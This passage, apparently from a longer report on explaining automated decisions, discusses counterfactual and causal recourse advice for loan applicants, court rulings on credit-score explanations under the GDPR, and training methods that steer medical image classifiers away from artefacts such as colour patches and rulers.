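Here $A$ is an action, such as getting a salary of $85,000; $h$ is the bank's decision rule; and $x_A$ is the applicant's record after the action and its consequences. The program computes $x_A$ in three steps. First, it works backwards through the causal equations $S$ to find what is particular to this applicant, here $2,500 of her savings. Second, it replaces the equation for whatever she acts on, here setting her salary to $85,000. Third, it runs the other equations forward and gets savings of 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

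Only $h$ comes from the bank's model. The rest requires knowledge from elsewhere:

| Part of the problem | Knowledge required | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal equations $S$ | How one circumstance affects another | Savings rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar of salary |
| Feasible actions $\mathcal F$ | What a person can do, and under which conditions | She can seek better pay but cannot become younger |
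| Plausible results $\mathcal P$ | Which records could belong to a real person | People who earn $85,000 often have about $28,000 saved |
| Cost | How hard each action is for this person | A $10,000 raise compared with $5,000 of extra savings |

Earlier methods mostly sorted inputs into those a person can change and those she cannot. Karimi and colleagues add inputs that a person can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which changes when salary or savings do. They also distinguish actions that add to an existing process from actions that replace it. An applicant who borrows from her family can keep saving from her salary, so the borrowed money adds to her savings. But a farmer who builds a heated greenhouse cancels the effect of altitude on temperature.

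The cost function is the least convincing part. Karimi and colleagues add up the changes a person makes, each divided by the range of that input in the data. By this measure, saving another $5,000 is about twice as hard as getting a $10,000 raise. Many employees would say the raise is harder. The measure isn't based on any knowledge of the applicant, and Karimi and colleagues call for research on what a cost function should look like.

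Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. One man of 32 had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a risk. The ordinary counterfactual was that he should be 38. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one kind of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures measure the effort saved if the causal equations are right. Karimi and colleagues fitted the equations to the same kind of records by linear regression and did not test them. The comparison could hardly have favoured the ordinary advice, because they prove that the least demanding action in their version never takes more effort than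 feasible ordinary advice that works.

Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known, but point out that ordinary counterfactuals also rely on a causal assumption, that the inputs do not affect one another. This is fair, but it doesn't help a bank decide what to tell an applicant. Later work, summarised in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proved that nobody can guarantee a recommended action will succeed without the full causal model. Given the causal graph but not its equations, a program can still look for actions that are very likely to succeed. An applicant could reasonably act on such a recommendation if the bank said it would probably work.

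### Following a path through real records

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, try to find achievable changes without a causal model. One of their examples is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who learns that he should double his salary, which may be hard unless he first gains new skills. Their program, FACE, treats each person in the training data as a point and links people with similar records. The length of the link between persons $i$ and $j$ is

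$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ estimates how common records are at a given point. A step through a region where few people are found therefore counts as longer. The program looks for the shortest route from the applicant to someone whom the model accepts with enough confidence and whose record is common enough.

Users apply domain knowledge by removing links. The developer can delete every link that would require a lower age or a different sex, and an applicant can delete those that require changes he would refuse, such as a divorce. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this knowledge essential. Measuring the distance between records raises the same problem as before, since someone still has to decide whether changing jobs is harder than moving house.

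In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated for the loan example, savings vary around 30 per cent of salary with a standard deviation of $2,500. The applicant's savings are one standard deviation above 30 per cent of her salary, and would still be if she earned $85,000 and had $28,000 saved. With a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000, they would be two standard deviations below, and with $75,000 and $30,000, three above. FACE would therefore probably lead her towards the $85,000 salary and $28,000 in savings, without anyone writing down an equation relating savings to salary.

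But the same data could arise if salary had no effect on savings and wealthy parents tended to provide both. In that case, a raise to $85,000 would leave her savings at $25,000, and the bank would refuse her again. FACE cannot distinguish these cases because its path runs through records of different people, and there is no evidence that any of them moved from one step to the next. Records that follow the same borrowers over several years would be much better.

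Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it found a smooth series of zeros leading to an eight. These tests demonstrate the algorithm but provide no evidence about advice to borrowers. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of them.

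Research on both approaches has continued. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the search for paths and applies it to environmental quality. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) takes strict limits from domain experts and uses causal methods to infer softer ones from the data. This saves the experts work, but the inferred limits depend on the assumptions behind the inference, as the story about wealthy parents illustrates.

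### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that make counterfactual advice look more useful than it is. One is that every change in an input corresponds to an action. An applicant can raise her income by asking for more pay, working longer hours or changing jobs, but a new job also resets her length of employment, which many lenders consider. Suppose the bank in the loan example deducted $10,000 from the score of anyone who had been in a job for less than a year (an invented rule). A raise to $85,000 from her current employer would get her the loan, but a new job would have to pay $89,000. A causal model can account for this if its designers list actions and work out everything each one changes. Karimi and colleagues recognised the problem and left it for later work.

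Another assumption is that the training data show how to compare the sizes of different changes. In one lender's data, a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in a competitor's to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the changes would be for that applicant. The obvious remedy is to ask, and several methods now accept personal preferences, but they remain largely untested on people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability (2026)* studies what happens when each person can change only some inputs, but it used no feedback from real users and drew the preferences at random from distributions its researchers chose.

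Counterfactual advice also leaves out the applicant's concerns beyond the loan. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay just because a bank told him to increase his length of employment. An applicant may also follow the advice and still be refused. If the bank tells her only to earn more and owe less, she may change jobs without knowing that this counts against her. Advice should therefore also include what she must not change. Offering several alternatives would help too, since she knows her circumstances better than the bank does.

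The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each input in a consistent direction, and gives a yes-or-no answer. If a model favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five, an applicant who overshoots the target would be worse off. Developers can prevent this by requiring the model's output to move in only one direction as an input increases. The yes-or-no answer is a problem because loans have interest rates. The changes that qualify an applicant for an expensive loan may be quite different from those that would get her a cheap one, and she may not realise that the explanation refers to the expensive one.

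Some of these remedies create new problems. To tailor its advice, the bank would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, which she may not want to share. If it offers many alternatives, outsiders may be able to use them to reconstruct the model. The bank can also choose the explanation that earns it the most interest. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law might require them to act in the applicant's best interests, as it does lawyers. Such a duty addresses the conflict of interest, but the bank still wouldn't know about circumstances she hasn't shared, such as a sick parent she looks after.

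### Advice that expires

If the applicant raises her income to $85,000, she is exactly at the threshold. If the bank raises the threshold to $230,000 while she is looking for better pay, she will need to earn $87,000. Banks routinely retrain their models, and even without new data the advice may depend on which model the bank happened to choose. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites research showing that a counterfactual for one model may not work for another that is equally good.

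According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. The bank might then have to lend to people it has good reason to consider too risky, for example after a recession. An expiry date on the promise would limit this risk. Research on "robust recourse" instead tries to recommend changes that would still succeed if the model shifted a little. This protects the bank but usually demands more of the applicant, who has to earn $87,000 in case the threshold rises, even if it never does.

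The advice can itself cause the model to change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) observes that most methods assume the model is fixed and nothing changes except through the individual's own actions. But if thousands of people follow the same advice from a bank, the bank's next training data will be different. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which advice is valid only if those who follow it would also be accepted by the best model for the resulting population. Whether advice meets this standard depends heavily on what people do to their finances to follow it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the repeated cycle of advice and retraining, and offers algorithms that provably converge under its assumptions.

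### A better score or a better borrower

Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family and pays it into her account. Her savings rise to $30,000 and the bank approves the loan. But she now owes her family $5,000, so if anything she is less able to repay the bank than when it refused her. A raise of $10,000 would have produced the same score and made repayment easier.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) shows that both ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues can recommend actions that change the prediction without improving the outcome. Both look for any change that alters the prediction, and many inputs predict an outcome without causing it. Certain keywords in a CV may be associated with good candidates, but adding them does not make anyone more competent. ICR recommends only actions that should improve the outcome itself, and the paper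 also shows how to build a model that then accepts people who have improved. ICR requires more domain knowledge than Karimi and colleagues' method because its causal graph has to include the causes of repayment as well as the links between the inputs.

One can object that the applicant asked how to get a loan, and that a bank which leaves out the easiest route is deciding for her. This objection has some force when the refusal was a mistake, because an applicant who would have repaid has nothing to improve, and a change that only corrects her score gives her the loan she should have had. In other cases the easy route may not help her much. A loan she cannot repay will harm her, and if many applicants top up their accounts with borrowed money, savings will stop predicting repayment and the bank will give savings less weight. The bank and the applicant then both have reason to prefer advice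 about real improvement, although she has to make the extra effort.

### What people do with the advice

Upadhyay and colleagues count over 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals since 2017, but far less research has examined whether people benefit from them. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, published by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos in 2025, reports experiments in which participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship. The participants read a refusal letter with an explanation and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. They also had a timetable that the program that generated the explanation did not take into account. The recommended courses sometimes fitted the timetable well and sometimes would delay the student.

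The main comparison was with reason codes, a plain list of the inputs that counted most. American lenders already give refused applicants something similar, because credit law requires them to state their principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Students got the internship about as often with either kind of explanation. But when the timetable conflicted with the recommendation, those whose counsellors had a counterfactual were accepted later. Participants' comments suggest this was because most of those with a counterfactual concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. Adding each reason's relative weight brought no significant improvement. In another experiment, students whose letters gave two counterfactuals were accepted more often than those with reason codes, but still later when the timetable conflicted with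 the recommendation. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least.

This result seriously challenges the idea that a more specific explanation is more useful. A counterfactual includes the designer's guess about what the person can do, and people seem to follow it even when they have information that should change their plans. The result may not apply to lending, because a list such as "income, savings" doesn't tell the loan applicant whether she is $1,000 or $100,000 short, and because the participants were planning for imaginary students, with no money or effort of their own at stake.

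Trials that follow real refused applicants are hard to find. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses records of 10,459 people who applied for credit secured on their homes, but simulates what would happen if they acted on the advice. The closest evidence from real borrowers is in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, which reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Those who received messages that their FICO score, a widely used American credit score, was available to them made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. Borrowers can evidently respond to information about their credit, but the messages were not counterfactual advice. A similar trial could give refused applicants either reason codes or counterfactuals, then record who reapplies, who gets a loan and who repays it.

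## An EU court ruling on explaining a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to afford it. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, to give the customer (known in the case as CK) meaningful information about the logic behind it. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more,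 but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

That court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK was false. The score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month.

She would have learned very little even from a true statement that the factors were weighted equally. In an invented example, a company rates a customer's age, sex and address from 0 to 100 and averages the three ratings. The operator requires an average of at least 50. A woman with ratings of 60, 50 and 10 averages 40, so she is refused the contract because of her low address rating, even though the weights are equal. With an address rating of 40, she would have averaged 50 and met the requirement.

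The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should see much more: the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure, whether CK had to be able to verify the company's explanation, and what should happen if that explanation contained trade secrets or other people's data.

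### How the Court read "meaningful information"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a program makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to learn that automated decision-making took place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

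Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble. The Court held that it does, because CK could not effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also compared translations of the article. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch text and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the English and German words can refer to either its intelligibility or its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to meet all of them.

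The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from this duty.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. For example, the invented customer could learn that she would have got the contract if her address had a rating of 40. She could use this information to contest the refusal, for instance by showing that the company had an old address or that she had always paid her bills.

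One such statement may still not be enough, because the Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. She could not learn from a statement about her address that the company also used her sex. A company would be safer listing all the data it used and then explaining how changes to the data would have affected the result.

### Two conditions, and who checks them

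The ruling gives fairly strong support to the idea that an accurate account of a computation can fail the person who needs it. The formula could be correct and still not meet the legal standard, since CK needed information she could use to contest a refusal. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful. "We gave your data equal weight" is short and easy to understand, so it would do well on a test of intelligibility alone, but it fails the legal standard if Dun & Bradstreet used some other procedure to rate CK as a bad risk. The Court required the company to explain why the "actual" profiling, if the Vienna court established that it took place, differed from the result the company had sent her.

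The ruling is less clear about how exact the explanation must be. Any concise account of a complicated model leaves something out. The Court did not say whether describing a simpler model that approximates the original, as Páez recommends, would count as explaining the procedure actually applied.

CK also can hardly tell whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had warned that if she could not verify the information, any company could send her something false. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to check that her personal data are correct, but it did not give her a right to the material she would need to recalculate the score.

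The regulator and the courts are better placed to check an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out applying an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR also gives regulators the power to obtain any information they need for their work. They can compare an explanation with the model without making the model public, but this check is not automatic.

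### What courts and regulators did next

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial services. It warned that companies could face fines and that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, because the answer has to concern the individual's own case. In Germany, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 after the company automatically rejected credit card applications and answered questions about the logic with boilerplate.

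German courts disagreed at first. In April 2025, a regional court in Munich held in LG München II (2025) that a credit agency did not have to give information about its logic where no automated decision under Article 22 had taken place, and that it could keep its algorithm secret in any case. Later that month, in LG Bayreuth (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth required an explanation of which data had affected a score, how, and with what weight, and rejected the trade secrecy defence.

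The most detailed application concerns SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press report, describes a man who applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96 per cent for him. This may sound good to a layperson, but the bank classed it as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided that SCHUFA must:

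- identify the kinds of data it used, including any about his neighbourhood;
- rank them by their influence on his score, and say how changes would alter it;
- explain why such data help to predict whether someone will pay;
- explain why 85.96 per cent counted as high risk.

SCHUFA does not have to reveal its formulas or comparison groups, and the court allowed an appeal.

The last two requirements go beyond the mechanism. Explaining why the data predict payment means giving a justification, as Clancey wanted for the tetracycline rule, and the risk label only makes sense to someone who knows how lenders grade these scores. The ranking is hard to specify because attribution methods can divide the same prediction among its inputs differently, as the bicycle forecasts showed, and some give credit to an input the model never uses. Since the court wants the data actually used, SCHUFA would need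 a method that leaves such inputs out. It would also have to base its reasons for including, say, an applicant's address on evidence about repayment, not on what sounded sensible afterwards.

SCHUFA had by then announced a simpler score. PPC Land reports that the new score reduces more than 250 possible factors to twelve, with published points that consumers can add up themselves. PwC Legal's list of the factors includes the number of credit cards someone holds, the age of the oldest card and the number of recent credit enquiries. Like the pneumonia model made of curves, this score needs no separate method to explain it. Some factors are still hard to act on, such as the age of the oldest card, which increases only with time.

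In Austria, the right to an explanation has become harder to use for people who can't link their score to a particular decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. A lower court sided with him because such scores could be decisive for customers. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had established only this possibility, not that anyone had used the score to make a particular decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). This makes it difficult for people to check a score before they apply for anything. Someone who was refused payment by invoice may also be denied an explanation if she can't show that her score was the reason.

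### Other duties to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover every decision that involves a program, since a bank employee may make the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills some of this gap. It applies to certain high-risk systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

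Article 86's start date is uncertain. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, changed the timetable shortly before then. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the original date still holds. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that nobody has the Article 86 right until December 2027.

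The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives more attention to context than either EU law. Its guidance, the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, predates a 2025 Act that changed the UK rules on automated decisions. It names five factors that should shape an explanation:

| Factor | What the organisation should consider |
|---|---|
| Domain | What people expect in this field, such as established lending standards for a mortgage |
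| Impact | How seriously the decision affects the person and society |
| Data | Whether the data are social or biological, and whether the person can change them |
| Urgency | How soon someone has to act |
| Audience | What the recipients know, and what the most vulnerable of them need |

For a case like CK's, the ICO's guidance would favour giving the reasons for the decision, the source of the data and the steps taken against discrimination, in plain language. The guidance also says that a mortgage applicant will expect reasoning that matches established lending standards. This is a weakness, because if the model used something else, an explanation that met this expectation would be plausible but false. The ICO drew the factors from research with members of the public, which is good evidence of what people want to know but not of whether knowing it helps them make better use of a decision.

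American law needs less interpretation on this point. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that the applicant's credit card balances are too high compared with the cards' limits. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on applying this rule to complex algorithms, but the duty comes from the regulation and applies whether or not that guidance remains in force.

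The American duty applies whether or not the decision was automated, so an applicant avoids the problem that defeated the Austrian complaint. But the reason about card balances gives her no figure to aim for. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how a change in the applicant's data would have changed the result. That would give her a figure, though she might follow it too closely, as people did in the experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues. The Wiesbaden court asked SCHUFA to rank the factors and to explain the effect of changing them.

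## Image classifiers trained to use medical concepts and ignore artefacts

A credit agency can list the data behind a score because each item has a name, but an image classifier works from pixels, and the patterns it picks up have no names until someone recognises them. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studies one such pattern in a public collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Developers use the collection to train neural networks to tell malignant growths from benign ones, for instance to help decide who needs a biopsy. About half of the benign images include a coloured patch near the lesion, and none of the malignant images do.

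An attribution map shades each part of an image by its influence on the output. Rieger and colleagues' maps showed an ordinary network using the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. This was informative about the mechanism, and the network's rule was even correct within the collection. Recognising the rule as an error requires knowing what the patches are. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) identifies them as colour calibration charts. A chart has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, and one could easily appear in a photograph of a melanoma.

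### A penalty for the wrong explanation

Physicians could edit the asthma curve in the pneumonia model directly, but a neural network has no single part that deals with patches. Rieger and colleagues changed the training instead. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to make its prediction error as small as possible. They added a second term:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(X),y\bigr)}_{\text{prediction error}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}\bigl(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\bigr)}_{\text{explanation error}}$$

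Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat\theta$ for their final values, $X$ for the training images and $y$ for the correct diagnoses. The network's predictions are $f_\theta(X)$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong they are. An attribution method produces the explanation $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, experts specify what it should be, $\text{expl}_X$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ measures the gap between the two. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this gap counts. For the skin images, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the importance of the patch and $\text{expl}_X$ is zero.

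In an invented example with $\lambda = 2$, one network has a prediction error of 0.30 and gives the patch an importance of 0.20, for a total of 0.70. Another has a prediction error of 0.35 and ignores the patch, for a total of 0.35. Training will favour the second network because its total is lower, even though it fits the diagnoses less well.

*Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes extra loss terms as a fairly standard way of giving a network domain knowledge. The term used by Rieger and colleagues differs in that it acts on an explanation. They measured importance by *contextual decomposition*, which follows a group of pixels through the network's layers and splits the final score into a part due to that group and a remainder. They called the whole method contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP).

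Its forerunner came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who cited the asthma case as a motivation. Their penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability that the image belongs to class $k$, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength. An expert sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the pixel should not matter and to 0 otherwise. The derivative is the *input gradient*, which measures how much the output would respond to a slight change in that pixel.

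Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. With a penalty for using the squares, it got about 96 per cent of the test images right, as did the same kind of network on digits without squares. They warn against choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out images, because those images usually contain the same artefact, so a network that uses it will score well. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the two kinds of error are about equal in size.

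### What the penalty achieved on skin images

Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. A program marked the patches without a doctor's help by dividing each image into regions and picking out those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This took little effort, but on darker skin the same rule might mark the skin itself. They warn that wrong or biased target explanations will yield a wrong and biased model.

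The table gives averages over three training runs. The F1 score combines the share of cancers the network finds and the share of its cancer warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
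| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of a network trained without the patched images, and leaving those images out is a much simpler remedy. The comparison with Ross and colleagues' penalty is also a little unfair, since their method needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train it in small batches and could not try many settings.

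More importantly, neither test set contains a cancer with a patch beside it, so these figures do not measure the danger that a network will classify such a cancer as benign because of the patch. The higher AUC on the full set is not evidence of reliance on patches, because the network trained without patches improved by about as much.

The maps showed less importance on the patches, as intended, but also revealed a second artefact, rulers. In a rough count, 13 per cent of the malignant images and 5 per cent of the benign ones showed a ruler or similar measure, because doctors often want a reference for size once they have diagnosed cancer. Both the ordinary and the penalised network had learned to use the rulers. The penalty did not prevent this because nobody had specified that rulers should have no importance.

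### Moving the patch

Nauta and colleagues tested for the danger directly, using the same kind of network on nearly the same images. They used a program to paint skin over the patches in photographs of benign lesions, and copied patches into photographs of malignant ones. They discarded malignant images in which the added patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. Then they counted how often the network's diagnosis flipped. To check that the painting itself did not cause the flips, they had first painted over random areas of images that had no patch.

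The ordinary network based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and adding a patch to malignant images significantly increased misdiagnoses. To correct this, Nauta and colleagues painted out the patches in the training images and retrained the network. This method works with any kind of classifier, but it too deals only with artefacts that somebody has noticed.

An attribution map cannot replace such a test. Suppose that a network adds two points to the "benign" score whenever an image contains a sufficiently bright patch. Removing the patch lowers the score by two points, but making it slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the input gradient and Ross and colleagues' penalty are both zero.

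In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that better saliency maps and better decisions did not always go together on real X-rays. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest images taken from the front or the back. In the training set, 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set 90 per cent came from the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table shows how much these boxes overlapped with the most important pixels, for two ways of drawing the map. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the pixels, divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

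| Training method | AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

GradMask penalises input gradients outside the box. It produced the best maps, but its diagnoses were no better than guessing. ActDiff penalises changes in the network's internal response when the pixels outside the box are shuffled. It produced the best diagnoses, but its maps were worse than the ordinary network's. In another experiment, on enlarged hearts, when the data contained no such shortcut, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

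One likely reason is that a box marks a region without specifying which features in it the network should use. The view from which an X-ray is taken changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the edges of the picture, so a network can use the shortcut without looking outside the box. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that they deliberately made the differences between training and test images large. Even given their result, maps can still help find possible shortcuts, as they did with the rulers. A test that removes or moves the suspected feature should then determine whether it matters and whether a remedy has worked.

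Some of these penalties suit current networks better than others. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) pointed out that contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer and might not work for networks based on attention. Such networks have since become common for images as well as text, so the limitation is more serious in 2026. Painting out an artefact avoids this limitation because it changes only the images.

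### Predicting the signs before the diagnosis

A *concept bottleneck model* restricts the network to what experts would use, rather than penalising it for using what it should ignore. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. The first part of the model, $g$, turns an image $x$ into values for a list of concepts named by experts. The second part, $f$, predicts the diagnosis from those values alone, so that $\hat y = f(g(x))$.

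Their main medical example was grading osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The ten concepts described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee, all signs that radiologists use to assign the grade. A made-up model with two concepts could calculate the grade as the average of its scores for narrowing and spurs. If both scores are 2, it predicts grade 2. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change that score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 1.

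There are three ways to train such a model:

- An *independent* model learns $f$ from the radiologists' concept values and $g$ separately from the images.
- A *sequential* model learns $g$ first, then learns $f$ from the values that $g$ predicts.
- A *joint* model learns both at once by minimising the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. On a scale of grades from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint models, which predict the concepts first, had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Predicting the concepts first therefore did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. Knee grading is a favourable case, though, because the concepts largely define the grade.

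Koh and colleagues imitated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and some of the gain may come from how the records were completed. If neither of a patient's knees had ever reached a standard threshold for osteoarthritis, radiologists had not assessed most of the signs, and the data set listed them as absent. These patients' "correct" concept values therefore resulted partly from their low grade.

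In one joint model, correcting the concept values made the predictions slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so training gave little weight to the concepts. The second part of the model had learned to use values that no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after, so it predicted less accurately from the true values.

Even a successful correction does not show how to treat a patient, because a concept such as swelling, Koh and colleagues' example, may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

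Bottlenecks can also partly protect against artefacts. Koh and colleagues trained models on bird photographs in which each species appeared against one kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept is less closely tied to any one background. However, an error rate of about half suggests that the backgrounds still had an effect.

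### Concepts that carry more than their names

The joint model that got worse when corrected is an early sign of what researchers now call *concept leakage*, in which a predicted concept contains information that its name does not suggest. A model usually reports a concept as a number between 0 and 1. It could report 0.9 for "bone spurs" when the X-ray came from a specialist clinic and 0.8 when it did not. A radiologist would read both as "spurs present", but the second part of the model could use the difference to predict the grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict that a person is male. Leakage is hard to notice because such a model can still predict its concepts accurately, and its final answers may not get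 worse.

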